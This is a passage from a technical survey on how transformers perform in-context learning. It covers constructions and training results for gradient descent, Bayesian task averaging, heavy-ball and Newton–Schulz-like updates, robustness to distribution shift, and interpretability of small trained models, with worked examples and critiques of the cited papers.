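In the theorem, this transformer has three layers, but the proof assumes that every column already contains both methods' predictions. Computing those predictions takes additional layers. If the two methods run in parallel, the total depth is three layers more than the depth of the deeper method. For 100 DANN updates, the total is 205 layers, including those for the starting point and the prediction.

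The printed weights of the last block also need two corrections. They return the sum of the two predictions when q is above the threshold and zero when it is below. Adding ω times the difference between the predictions to the DANN prediction fixes this. The weights also require the query's prediction in every column, although column j holds only the prediction for $x_j$. This can be fixed by taking each column's predictions from its own query vector.

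The sample-size condition is harder to repair. The theorem requires the number of target inputs, n′, to be at least ln(n′)/ε³, which is about 9,100 for ε = 0.1. But the density estimate averages over source inputs, so the condition should apply to their number instead. The exponent 3 is also correct only for one-dimensional inputs. In d dimensions, the standard rate for such densities has exponent d + 2, which means about 117,000 inputs for d = 2 and the same ε.

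### Is overlap the right test?

Overlap between the source and target distributions makes importance weighting possible, but not necessarily accurate. Suppose the source inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target inputs follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. Both densities are positive everywhere, so the rule picks importance weighting. But the average squared weight is e⁹, about 8,100, so 10,000 weighted source examples provide little more information than one target example.

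A threshold on the density would catch this case, but the result would then depend on sample size. If source and target are the same normal distribution, the lowest source density among 10 target inputs is typically about 0.1. Among 1,000 target inputs it is about 0.002, because a larger sample reaches further into the tails. With δ = 0.01, the test selects importance weighting for the small sample and DANN for the large one, although neither sample needs correcting. Hataya and colleagues assume bounded inputs, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because a density can also come close to zero on a bounded set.

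The test also can't check the other assumption behind importance weighting, that the same input has the same distribution of labels in both populations. If the target contains the same inputs as the source but with the two labels swapped, the overlap is perfect and the weighted classifier gets every answer wrong. No test that uses only unlabelled target inputs can detect this.

### An eight-layer model on moons and digits

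Hataya and colleagues trained transformers with eight layers and eight heads on two problems. In the first, the two classes form interlocking half-moons in the plane, and the target is the source rotated by up to 60° in either direction. In the second, the inputs are 8 × 8 images of two kinds of digit, and the target's background is the complementary colour of the source's. The baselines were importance weighting with uLSIF, a DANN with two-layer networks, and the same network trained only on the source.

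Hataya and colleagues plot accuracies averaged over five runs but do not give the numbers. They describe the transformer as consistently much better than all three baselines on both problems.

This advantage is weak evidence for the construction, because eight layers can implement only a few of the DANN baseline's 10,000 updates. Pretraining is a simpler explanation. The half-moon model trained on 640,000 random datasets, and its loss used the true labels of target queries, which the baselines never had. It could learn to estimate the rotation from the target inputs and rotate the decision boundary to match. The shape of the moons fits two rotations, half a turn apart and with opposite labels, but pretraining limited rotations to 60°, which rules one of them out.

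Neither experiment required a choice between methods, because each problem had its own transformer. In the half-moons problem, Gaussian noise makes both densities positive everywhere, so the rule would always pick importance weighting. But the labels rotate with the points, which breaks the assumption behind importance weighting. For the digits, the rule would nearly always pick DANN, since images with clearly different backgrounds don't overlap.

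### Averaging over tasks

A transformer can adapt its method to the prompt without any explicit selection. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) divides the theory of in-context learning into two views, one in which the model runs an algorithm on the context and one in which it approximates a Bayes rule. The second view starts from the pretraining loss. If this is the squared error and the tasks come in K types, the best possible prediction is

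$$
\sum_{k=1}^K P(k\mid\text{examples})\,f_k(x_q),
$$

where $f_k$ is the best predictor for type k. The formula has no threshold and holds no examples back.

Suppose one type predicts 6 and has probability 0.6, the other predicts 8, and one of the two values is exactly right. Choosing 6 gives an expected squared error of 1.6, while the probability-weighted average, 6.8, gives 0.96. If the first type has probability 0.99 instead, choosing 6 gives 0.04 and averaging gives 0.0396, so choosing is almost as good.

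The probabilities can become that lopsided after very few examples. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) uses hidden one-to-one maps on the numbers 0 to 15. Half of the maps are rotations, which add a fixed number and wrap around after 15, and the rest are random. One example fits both types equally well. A second example that fits the same rotation raises the probability that the map is a rotation to 0.938, and a third raises it to 0.995, because a random map would rarely match a rotation by chance.

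Dalal and colleagues trained a small transformer on such sequences. The entropy of its predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, differed from the Bayesian value by 0.12 bits on average. When they relabelled the symbols at random in every sequence and gave the order of the symbols in a header, the difference rose to 1.28 bits. Relabelling doesn't change the Bayesian answer, so this transformer had not learned Bayesian averaging in general. On maps that can be recognised by matching symbols alone, a transformer came within 0.01 bits of the Bayesian value, even with relabelling.

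Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, prove that uncertainty about the task type vanishes exponentially fast as examples accumulate. They split the error into the model's distance from the Bayesian prediction and the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect Bayesian. They bound the first part for a simplified transformer that gives all examples equal attention. Without query-key scores, its attention can't carry out the gradient steps described in earlier sections.

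*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma, Wang and Samworth, 2025) studies tasks whose difficulty varies from prompt to prompt. Rougher functions are harder to learn. In three dimensions, eight times as many examples cut the error bound to a quarter when the smoothness is 3, but only to about a third when it is 1.5. Ma and colleagues prove that a transformer pretrained on a mixture of smoothness levels achieves the best possible rate at each level without being told the level. The Bayesian average itself adapts to the smoothness, so the proof doesn't need a smoothness test.

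The theorem allows as few as three layers but gives no explicit width or amount of pretraining data. It also assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss. In a simulation with 30 examples per prompt, a 24-layer model's error fell as smoothness increased, in rough agreement with the theory.

Ma and colleagues argue that their approach gives a guarantee for each level of difficulty, whereas earlier approaches bound an average that hard tasks tend to dominate. This criticism doesn't apply to the noise example of Bai and colleagues, because their proof covers each noise level separately.

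The two accounts also overlap, because the exact Bayesian prediction for mixed noise levels is a weighted average of K ridge regressions. A transformer could run the same K linear solves under either account, and only the weights in the last few layers would differ.

Experiments by Bai and colleagues offer a hint about those weights. They trained one GPT-2-style model on 20-dimensional regression with noise of standard deviation 0.1 or 0.5, and it nearly matched ridge regression with the right penalty at both noise levels and every prompt length. With 20 examples and the lower noise, a standard large-dimension approximation gives the best ridge predictor an error of about 0.10, excluding the noise in the new label. Holding out five examples and fitting to the other 15 would raise that error to about 0.28. The trained model therefore probably didn't hold out that many examples, though it may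 have inferred the noise level another way.

The weights need not be Bayesian probabilities either. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) trains transformers on sequences in which each token depends on an earlier one at a fixed distance, which varies between sequences. The paper constructs a three-layer transformer that averages the normalised transition probabilities for each distance, then weights the distance by the exponential of that average. Trained models appear to behave much like this construction. How transformers select the right rule in general is still an open question, according to *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026).

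## Does training find these algorithms, and do they hold up on new data?

Most of the theorems so far show only that suitable weights exist. On whether training finds them, theorists have the fullest answer for one layer of linear attention. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, consider noiseless prompts with N examples, Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ, and a true w whose coordinates are independent with variance 1. They prove that the pretraining loss reaches its minimum at weights that take one gradient step from zero, with a preconditioner P in place of the step size. P has the same eigenvectors as Σ. Where Σ has the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, P has

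$$
\frac{1}{\frac{N+1}{N}\lambda_i+\frac1N\sum_k\lambda_k}.
$$

With one coordinate, the formula is easy to derive. Let a be the average of the squared inputs in the prompt. The layer predicts $p\,a\,w\,x_q$ and should predict $w\,x_q$, so the best p minimises the average of (pa − 1)², which gives p = E[a]/E[a²]. Since a has mean λ and variance 2λ²/N, the best p is 1/(λ(1 + 2/N)), which is smaller than the 1/λ that would be best if a always equalled λ. With two examples per prompt, the best p is half of 1/λ, because a larger p would make the predictions too large on prompts with unusually large inputs.

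Suppose Σ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. As the pretraining prompt length N grows, P approaches the inverse of Σ, with entries ¼ and 1. For N = 10 the entries are 0.20 and 0.63, and one step recovers on average 82% of the first coordinate of w and 63% of the second. The sum in the denominator acts like a ridge penalty that shrinks the estimate more in the low-variance direction and fades as N grows. Because the penalty is fixed by the prompt length in pretraining, a model pretrained on ten-example prompts still recovers on average only 82% and 63% when it gets ten thousand examples.

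A single layer can also predict rather poorly even with its best weights. With 20-dimensional inputs with identity covariance and 40 examples, the formula implies an error of 21/61, or 34%, of the label variance. Least squares makes no error on these noiseless prompts.

Ahn and colleagues prove a similar result for ReLU attention with identity covariance, provided that one row of the key-query matrix is zero. With ReLU attention, the best step size in the 20-dimensional example is 0.96 instead of 0.66, because the ReLU discards about half of the examples, those with negative scores.

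Training can reach the optimum for linear attention even though the loss is not convex. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves this for suitable starting weights under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The proof uses the exact average loss over all possible prompts, while real training takes finite steps on a sample of them.

### Several layers, and one layer used repeatedly

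The results for deeper models are weaker. Ahn and colleagues first restrict the weights so that each layer changes only the y row. L layers are then equivalent to L gradient steps, each with its own preconditioner. For two layers, identity covariance and symmetric preconditioners, they prove that a pair of diagonal matrices achieves the lowest loss possible under these restrictions.

For L layers, the paper assumes that w has covariance Σ⁻¹ and considers weights whose preconditioners are all multiples of Σ⁻¹. It shows that the gradient of the loss comes arbitrarily close to zero within this family. A point where the gradient is zero, called a critical point, could be the global minimum, a worse local minimum or a saddle. The proof finds a path inside the family along which the loss falls as fast as it would under gradient flow. Since the loss can't go below zero, the gradient must get arbitrarily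 close to zero along this path. This doesn't rule out other critical points, and the paper proves that the loss can have several.

Their experiments suggest that the trained weights do belong to this family. They trained three layers on prompts with 20 examples of five-dimensional inputs, and the loss fell close to zero. In the run whose weights they print, the preconditioners are Σ⁻¹ times about 0.69, 0.43 and 1.71. A step of size a removes the error at the eigenvalue 1/a, so these three remove it at 1.45, 2.33 and 0.58. When the inputs are rescaled to identity covariance, the eigenvalues for such prompts lie roughly between 0.25 and 2.25, so training has spread the three steps over the range, much as Chebyshev iteration would.

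Ahn and colleagues also study layers that may change the x rows. At the corresponding critical points, each layer subtracts a multiple c of $Ax_i$ from every $x_i$, where A is again the average of $x_ix_i^\top$. With identity covariance, this turns an eigenvalue μ of A into μ(1 − cμ)². For c = ⅓, eigenvalues of 0.5 and 1.5 become 0.347 and 0.375, and the condition number falls from 3 to 1.08. Trained three-layer models approached this form too, but the theorem again covers only critical points.

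Reusing a single layer makes the global optimum easier to find because it leaves only one preconditioner to choose. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024), also by Gatmiry and colleagues, describes the global minimisers for any number of loops, within a restricted set of weights. L loops take L gradient descent steps with the same preconditioner, which approaches Σ⁻¹ as prompts get longer. *Context Collapse* (2026) confirms this limit by direct calculation for two loops and two dimensions. Gatmiry and colleagues also prove that gradient flow gets close to the minimum when Σ is the identity.

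Their error bound for the looped model was worse, for every number of loops, than the error of order d²/N that one pass through one layer achieves. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025), by Huang and colleagues, improves on this bound. In their analysis, the looped model is strictly better than a single pass from two loops on, and a number of loops of order log d can make the loss as small as desired. Looping still can't vary the step sizes as Chebyshev iteration does, so it needs far more passes when κ is large.

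### Learning from a teacher

Another way to train a layer is to have it copy single steps of a known algorithm, and then apply it repeatedly. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, do this for classification with softmax attention. The labels $y_i$ are 1 or −1. Write $z_i=y_ix_i$, so that a classifier θ is right about example i when $\theta^\top z_i$ is positive. They use the exponential loss

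$$
\ell(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_i e^{-\theta^\top z_i},\qquad
-\frac{\nabla \ell(\theta)}{\ell(\theta)}=\sum_i\frac{e^{-\theta^\top z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta^\top z_j}}\,z_i .
$$

The right-hand side is exactly the output of one softmax head with score $-\theta^\top z_i$ and value $z_i$. Adding a multiple of it to θ is a step of normalised gradient descent, which divides the gradient by the current loss. Two examples with $\theta^\top z_i$ equal to 0 and 2 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the step mostly follows the worse-fitted one. Plain gradient descent moves in the same direction, but its steps shrink as the fit improves. Once $\theta^\top z_i=5$ for every example, the loss is 0.0067, and a plain step is 0.67% as long as a normalised one.

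Zhang and Cao train a layer to match a teacher that takes one plain gradient step from a random θ of length 1. They assume Gaussian inputs with variance σ² in each coordinate, at least on the order of d² examples per prompt, weights that start at zero, and gradient descent on the exact average loss. Under these conditions, training converges to a layer that takes a normalised step.

Zhang and Cao take this as a sign that transformers can discover algorithms different from the teacher's, but a simpler explanation is that softmax divides by the sum of exponentials regardless of training. At a random θ the loss is close to $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ in every prompt (1.65 for σ = 1), so on the training data the normalised step differs from the teacher's by a nearly constant factor, which the value matrix can absorb. Zhang and Cao also prove that training changes only two numbers in the weights, and every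 positive setting of those two gives normalised gradient descent on rescaled inputs, so the layer had no other algorithm to learn. The difference from the teacher helps only after training, when the layer runs in a loop and the loss gets small.

### Heavy-ball steps

Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, report a clearer departure from the teacher. Their model has one layer of linear attention and must output w itself. It writes each estimate $w_t$ into a new column of the prompt, with a marker for its position, and reads the whole prompt again to produce the next. This is a simple form of chain of thought. Because the old estimates stay in the prompt, the layer can use more than the latest one, as the heavy-ball method requires:

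$$
w_{t+1}=w_t-\alpha_t(Aw_t-b)+\beta_t(w_t-w_{t-1}).
$$

The last term carries on part of the previous move, like momentum.

With only a gradient-descent teacher, the model learns gradient descent, as Huang and colleagues had already found. Heavy-ball steps appear after a second stage of training, in which the model works from its own estimates and the target at every step is the true w. Rewarding closeness to w at every step favours the heavy-ball method because, for these data and with the best coefficients, it gives the lowest expected error of any method that uses one polynomial of the same degree for every prompt.

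Heavy-ball can reduce the error much faster than gradient descent. The experiments use twice as many examples as dimensions, and the eigenvalues of A lie roughly between 0.09 and 2.9. Gradient descent with the teacher's step size of 0.5 multiplies the slowest component of the error by about 0.96 per step, compared with about 0.71 for heavy-ball. After the 24 steps that Cai and Cao allow, 35% of that component remains with gradient descent and 0.02% with heavy-ball. The model trained in both stages closely matched a well-tuned heavy-ball method. Without position markers, it did no better than gradient descent. Second-stage training from random weights failed with infinite or undefined gradients.

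The theorem covers a narrower case. It assumes gradient flow, at least ten times as many examples as dimensions, special starting weights and one block of the key-query matrix fixed at zero. The number of steps can grow only like $(\log d)^{1/4}$, where d is the dimension. Guaranteeing that the model is within a relative error ε of heavy-ball therefore requires d to be at least of order $e^{(\ln 1/\epsilon)^4}$. Ignoring constants, that is about 10¹² for ε = 0.1 and 10¹⁹⁵ for ε = 0.01. The small experiments used 12 and 16 dimensions and none of these restrictions on the weights, so they are better evidence than the proof of what happens in practice.

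### Improving a policy in context

In reinforcement learning, the prompt records an agent's states, actions and rewards, and the aim is to choose better actions. The classical algorithm SARSA estimates the value of an action as $w^\top\phi$, where φ is a vector of features of the state and action. After each move it computes the temporal-difference error

$$
\delta_i=r_{i+1}+\gamma w^\top\phi_{i+1}-w^\top\phi_i ,
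$$

the amount by which the reward plus the discounted value of the next move exceeds the estimate. It then adds α times the average of $\delta_i\phi_i$ to w.

This update has the same form as the gradient step for least squares. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) gives a single linear head that computes it, with $\delta_i$ as the score and $\alpha\phi_i$ as the value. The paper does the same for actor-critic methods, which also update the policy directly.

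Their convergence theorem applies only when training to imitate SARSA starts close enough to the correct weights, in which case gradient flow approaches them exponentially fast. It also requires that two blocks of weights start at zero, that features and rewards are bounded, and that the training tasks are varied enough that every direction of error shows up in training and none cancels out. The theorem covers copying the SARSA update and doesn't guarantee a good policy. In experiments, trained models recovered the predicted weight structure and closely matched the algorithms they were trained to imitate on unseen tasks.

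### When the ideal solution doesn't fit the layer

Independent Gaussian inputs keep these problems tractable. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces these inputs with Markov chains, in which each state depends on the one before. Every example in the prompt is a short chain of 0s and 1s whose last state is the label. The transition probabilities change from prompt to prompt.

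The output of a linear layer depends on sums of products between a value weight $b_i$ and a key-query weight $a_{kj}$. Treating each sum as a free variable makes the loss strictly convex, and a linear solve finds its only minimum. For chains of five states, however, just 25 weights determine 60 of these variables, so there may be no weights that produce the values at that minimum, and Ding and colleagues give an example where none exist.

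They also state that finding matching weights is NP-hard, which would mean that no algorithm is likely to do it quickly for all sizes, but this looks too strong as stated. For each input coordinate j, the ideal values are the coefficients of a quadratic polynomial in a vector s, which must equal $(b^\top s)(a_j^\top s)$. A quadratic polynomial splits into two linear factors in at most one way, apart from scaling and order. For example, $2s_1^2 + 5s_1s_2 + 2s_2^2$ factors only as $(2s_1 + s_2)(s_1 + 2s_2)$. A program can therefore factor one polynomial, try each factor as b, and check whether it divides the others, all in polynomial time. The published proof fixes some variables and adds constraints, so it seems to establish hardness for a wider class of equations.

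Even a correct hardness result of this kind wouldn't show that training fails, because training only has to find good weights, not optimal ones. The shortage of weights in one layer matters more. On chains with three possible states, Ding and colleagues' models averaged 55% accuracy with one layer and 98% with three.

### New tasks

Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems*, ask what happens when the tasks after pretraining come from a different distribution. Each of their tasks is an invertible matrix A. The prompt contains right-hand sides $x_i$ with their solutions $y_i=A^{-1}x_i$, and the model must solve the system for a new right-hand side. It never receives A, so this is regression on solved examples and not the iterative solving of earlier sections. One linear layer predicts

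$$
U\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m y_ix_i^\top\Big)V\,x_q ,
$$

where U and V come from the weights. For a long prompt, the bracket approaches A⁻¹Σ, so U = I and V = Σ⁻¹ give the right answer for every A.

With K pretraining tasks, N examples in each pretraining prompt and m ≤ N examples in the test prompt, Cole and colleagues bound the squared error by a constant times

$$
\frac1m+\frac1{N^2}+\frac1{\sqrt K}.
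$$

The pretraining length N appears squared in the bound because the best V for prompts of that length differs from Σ⁻¹ by an amount of order 1/N. The last term improves to 1/K under a condition that is hard to check, though the paper's experiments agree with the faster rate. The bound assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss on the sampled tasks.

Pretraining tasks are diverse relative to shifted tasks if all weights that are optimal for the pretraining tasks, in the limit of long prompts, are also optimal for the shifted tasks. Diversity is sufficient for the error on the shifted tasks to vanish as the data grow, and the part of the bound due to the shift shrinks like 1/m.

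A small case shows how diversity can fail. Let Σ = I, and let every pretraining matrix be diagonal. Then U = diag(1, 2) and V = diag(1, ½) are optimal, because the 2 and the ½ cancel in UA⁻¹V. For a new task the result can be wrong:

$$
A^{-1}=\begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{bmatrix},\qquad
UA^{-1}V=\begin{bmatrix}2&0.5\\2&2\end{bmatrix}.
$$

Longer prompts don't help, but adding this one matrix to a pretraining set that contains the identity and diag(1, 2) removes the problem. The identity forces V = U⁻¹, so U must commute with every A⁻¹ in the set. Only diagonal matrices commute with diag(1, 2), and among those only multiples of the identity commute with the new matrix. The weights then work for all tasks, including ones far from the pretraining set.

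The paper's abstract calls diversity necessary as well as sufficient, but the proof of necessity is a worst-case example like the one above, which shows that some optimal weights fail. The weights U = V = I are also optimal on diagonal tasks and work everywhere, and training might find them. In ordinary regression with one output, U is a single number, so this kind of failure can't occur.

### New inputs

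A change in the inputs does more damage. Take the layer from the start of this section, pretrained on long prompts with Σ = diag(4, 1), so that P = diag(¼, 1). On a new prompt whose inputs have covariance Σ′, the estimate of w approaches PΣ′w as examples accumulate. If Σ′ = diag(1, 4) and the true w is (1, 1), the estimate is (0.25, 4). The expected squared error is

$$
1\cdot(0.25-1)^2+4\cdot(4-1)^2\approx 36.6 ,
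$$

while always answering 0 would give 5 and least squares would be exact. The general formula for the error in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the same value for long, noiseless prompts. Cole and colleagues' bound for shifted inputs likewise contains a term, the size of Σ − Σ′, that no amount of data removes.

Varying the covariance during pretraining does not make a single layer accurate for every covariance. If the inputs are one-dimensional, with variance 1 in half of the prompts and 3 in the rest, the best fixed step size for long prompts is 5/14, which recovers 36% of w in the first case and 107% in the second. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves that gradient flow still reaches the best weights when covariances are random, but those weights are a compromise. Two layers with step sizes 1 and ⅓ would recover w exactly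 in both cases.

More loops can also help. After L loops with the same P, the error is (I − PΣ′)ᴸ times its initial value. If Σ′ = diag(2, 1.5), PΣ′ has entries 0.5 and 1.5, and every loop halves the error, so five loops reduce it to 3%. If Σ′ = diag(1, 4), each loop multiplies one component of the error by −3, so looping makes the prediction worse. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) finds that, in training, a linear transformer given more iterations before its final answer moves towards a generic gradient-descent solver and does better on new distributions, even though its loss on the training distribution was already zero.

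Zhang and Cao's looped classifier also works on new input distributions. They bound the error in the classifier's direction by a term that falls like 1/L plus one of order d/N, up to logarithms, for any log-concave input distribution (a class that includes Gaussian, uniform and Laplace distributions) with mean zero and full-rank covariance. Its training inputs had equal variance in all directions, so it has no fitted preconditioner that could be wrong for new data.

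Larger nonlinear transformers give mixed results. According to *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024), the models of Garg and colleagues handled inputs confined to a random subspace but performed worse when the eigenvalues of the covariance fell off like 1/i², which gives a condition number of κ = 400 in 20 dimensions. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) improved its transformer's performance on shifted inputs by drawing a new variance between 0 and 2 for each coordinate in every training sequence. It is unclear why larger models can handle shifted inputs, according to the survey.

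Fitting the training distribution closely also has advantages. Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, pretrained one transformer on all quadratic polynomials in five variables, which have 21 coefficients, and another on a hidden two-dimensional subspace of them. They tested both on new tasks from the subspace:

| Examples | Pretrained on the subspace | Pretrained on all quadratics | Ridge regression |
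|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.078 | 0.667 | 0.677 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.500 | 0.478 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.267 | 0.038 |

The specialised model needs few examples because it only has to identify two unknowns. The general model performs much worse than ridge regression at 20 examples, so its training did not find an accurate ridge solve.

### Capacity

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, argue that larger models tolerate larger shifts in the tasks. They measure a shift by the Wasserstein distance ρ, roughly how far the task vectors must move to turn one distribution into the other. For attention heads of dimension h, they bound the increase in the worst-case error by

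$$
C_1\,\rho\,\sqrt{d/h}+C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N}+O(1/N).
$$

They conclude from this that the tolerable ρ grows like √h. But the second term doesn't contain h, so for a fixed prompt length the bound supports this growth only up to a limit. With their value C₂ = ½ and N = 100, an allowed increase of 0.1 limits ρ to 1.4, however large the heads are.

The paper's starting point is also doubtful. Its first lemma is that an optimally trained layer of linear attention performs exact ridge regression. The lemma cites Ahn and colleagues, but their theorem gives a single preconditioned gradient step. The 34% error in the 20-dimensional example shows how different the two can be. The paper's computer-checked proofs in Lean cover the later derivations but not this lemma.

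The simulations show the predicted trend. As h rose from 4 to 1,024, the tolerable shift grew like $h^{0.45}$, or about twelvefold, compared with sixteenfold for a square root. Tests on 21 pretrained language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters agreed with the prediction only qualitatively, and models that were poor at in-context learning to begin with did not show the robustness.

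## What do small trained transformers compute when they are taken apart?

Different algorithms can make the same predictions, so a match with a transformer's predictions doesn't show which algorithm it runs, though a clear mismatch can rule one out. For example, nine Newton–Schulz steps can return exactly the same estimate as 512 gradient steps.

Researchers therefore also look inside the network. A probe is a small model trained to recover some quantity, such as the current estimate of w, from the vectors of one layer. If the probe succeeds at layer 12 but not at layer 2, the layers in between have made the quantity available. Later layers may still not use it, and a flexible probe may do part of the calculation itself.

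The weights give stronger evidence because they determine what a layer does on every prompt, but people can interpret them only if they follow a simple pattern. To test an interpretation, researchers replace the trained weights with a formula that has a few numbers per layer, then run the simplified network on new prompts. If the predictions hardly change, the network didn't need the details the formula omits on those prompts. There may still be more than one way to describe what the formula computes.

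### The first experiments

In 2022, Garg and colleagues judged their model only by its accuracy, which was close to that of least squares. Akyürek and colleagues narrowed down which algorithm a model might be using by testing it on prompts where textbook methods give different answers. With fewer than eight examples of eight-dimensional inputs, many weight vectors w fit perfectly. Least squares picks the shortest, and the predictions of their 16-layer model matched it. With noisy labels, the model's predictions were closest to those of ridge regression with λ suited to the noise.

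The closest match among the methods compared depended on the model's depth. A single gradient step came closest to a one-layer model, though the fit was poor. Ridge regression came closest to models with two to four layers, and least squares to models with eight or more.

They also used probes on four-dimensional problems, and recovered $X^\top y$ at about layer 7 and $w$ at about layer 12, the order in which a solver would need them. Probes with a hidden layer did better than linear ones, so the model doesn't store these quantities as plainly as the constructions do. As a control, they trained another model on tasks in which $w$ never changed, so that it had nothing to learn from the prompt. Probes did much worse on that model, which suggests that the original probes weren't doing the whole calculation themselves.

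von Oswald and colleagues compared weights in their 2022 paper. Besides finding that a trained layer matched their gradient-descent construction, they averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones, and the resulting network had the same loss. Two networks that reach the same answers by different means would usually not survive such averaging.

Fu and colleagues reported in 2023 that deeper models improve from layer to layer at a pace that resembles Newton's method, which is much faster than gradient descent. The two findings are compatible because the architectures differ. If L layers of linear attention change only the labels, the error polynomial from the section on linear systems has degree at most L. If they also change the inputs, as in the three-layer models of Ahn and colleagues, the degree can reach

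$$
1+3+9+\dots+3^{L-1}=\frac{3^L-1}{2}.
$$

For one layer, both counts are 1 because the first step of the faster method is a gradient step, so a one-layer model can't show a difference between the methods. For six layers, the counts are 6 and 364.

### One update rule from matrix completion

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, read such a faster method directly from the weights. They trained linear-attention models to fill in the missing block D of a matrix

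$$
\begin{bmatrix}A&C\\B&D\end{bmatrix}.
$$

Regression is a special case in which the columns of A are the example inputs, B contains their labels, C is the query and D is its missing label. The training matrices were 20 × 20 with rank 10, and D was the 2 × 2 corner. A had the same rank as the whole matrix, so without noise the visible blocks determine D, and $D = BA^{-1}C$ if A is invertible.

The models worked almost as well with one head per layer as with eight. Their key-query and value-output products were nearly diagonal, with three numbers per layer, and replacing the weights by those numbers gives

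$$
\begin{aligned}
A&\leftarrow A-\eta\rho\,AA^\top A, & C&\leftarrow C-\gamma\rho\,AA^\top C,\\
B&\leftarrow B-\eta\rho\,BA^\top A, & D&\leftarrow D-\gamma\rho\,BA^\top C,
\end{aligned}
$$

where ρ is 1 divided by the square of A's largest singular value. Lutz and colleagues call this rule EAGLE. Over four layers, it reproduced the trained model's internal values with a mean squared difference of at most about 0.0005 per entry.

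The right-hand column produces the prediction. Each layer subtracts a combination of the example inputs from the query C, and the same combination of their labels from D. If every label is W times its input, this leaves D − WC unchanged. D starts at zero, so once C has shrunk to zero, −D equals the missing block. For example, if A = 2, B = 6, C = 5 and γ = 1, one step takes C to 0 and D to −15.

The left-hand column makes C shrink faster. Suppose A has singular values 1 and 0.1. If A stayed fixed and γ = 1, the first step would remove all of C's component along the first singular direction, but each step would remove only 1% of the component along the second, so reducing that component a thousandfold would take 688 steps. Updating A shrinks its large singular value more than its small one. With η = ⅓, their ratio falls from 10 to 6.7, 4.5, 3.0, 2.1, 1.5, 1.2, 1.04 and 1.002, and nine layers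 are enough for the thousandfold reduction.

Lutz and colleagues prove that, with η = ⅓ and γ = 1, the number of layers needed grows only logarithmically with this ratio. The trained models had η ≈ 1 and γ ≈ 1.9, which the theorem doesn't cover. With η = 1, the update sends A's largest singular value to zero and loses that direction. The trained models probably avoid this because their weights contain a fixed scale, set by the largest matrix in a typical training batch, and most matrices are smaller. EAGLE measures the scale of each matrix separately, so it is an idealized version of what the models do.

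The 2022 paper by von Oswald and colleagues had already found this update for single labels and interpreted it as preconditioned gradient descent. Lutz and colleagues object that training never showed the model a parameter W to optimise, and that the repeated conditioning of A is closer to Newton–Schulz. Experiments on these networks can't settle the disagreement, because both interpretations give the same formulas. The updates of C and D are gradient steps and those of A and B are Newton–Schulz steps, up to scale. But someone who considered only the gradient steps would expect the model to need far more layers than it does.

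Two restricted architectures learned the same rule. In the first, each head could read only its own share of the data, as if the data were split across machines. The heads learned to pass on only their updates to C and D. In the second, the attention matrices had rank 5 instead of 18, and the weights looked like a random projection followed by the same update. This interpretation is less exact, because two matrices that the formula treats as equal differed by 28%.

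As a standalone solver for 240 × 240 systems, EAGLE needed about 100 times fewer iterations than conjugate gradient when the ratio of singular values was 10,000. But each iteration multiplies whole matrices, which takes roughly 240 times as much arithmetic as multiplying a matrix by a vector, so EAGLE does not reduce the total arithmetic. Needing fewer iterations still suits a transformer, because its attention blocks multiply matrices anyway and its number of layers is limited.

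### Training with random rotations

Softmax weights are harder to read. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*, dealt with this by changing the network. Each prompt contained 15 linear equations in 15 unknowns, Xw = y, and a query. The model had only attention, with one head in each of up to 30 layers. In every layer, one random rotation mixed the equations and another mixed the coordinates, and the inverse rotations then restored the original layout. (Reflections count as rotations here.)

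Neither rotation changes the problem, but a layer can no longer rely on particular coordinates. The only matrices that treat all directions alike are multiples of the identity, and the trained weights came close to this form, with one number γ for the scores and one number α for the values. Write U for the rotation of the equations and $G=XX^\top$ for the inner products of the examples. With only these two numbers per layer, the update is

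$$
K=\text{softmax}(\gamma\,UGU^\top),\qquad M=I+\alpha\,U^\top KU,\qquad X\leftarrow MX,\qquad y\leftarrow My .
$$

The simplified network's predictions closely matched those of the 30-layer models, with an R² above 0.98. The mean squared error changed by 0.0064, or 0.6% of the variance of the labels, which could still be large compared with the error of a very accurate solver.

Each new equation is a combination of old ones, so the same w still solves the system, but how hard the system is to solve changes from layer to layer. The median condition number of G fell from about 3,000 at the first layer to below 10 at the best one. It rose again in some layers, particularly near the end, because training rewarded only the final prediction.

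A system of two equations shows how this works. Let the inputs be (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). Their inner product is −0.8, and

$$
G=\begin{bmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{bmatrix}
$$

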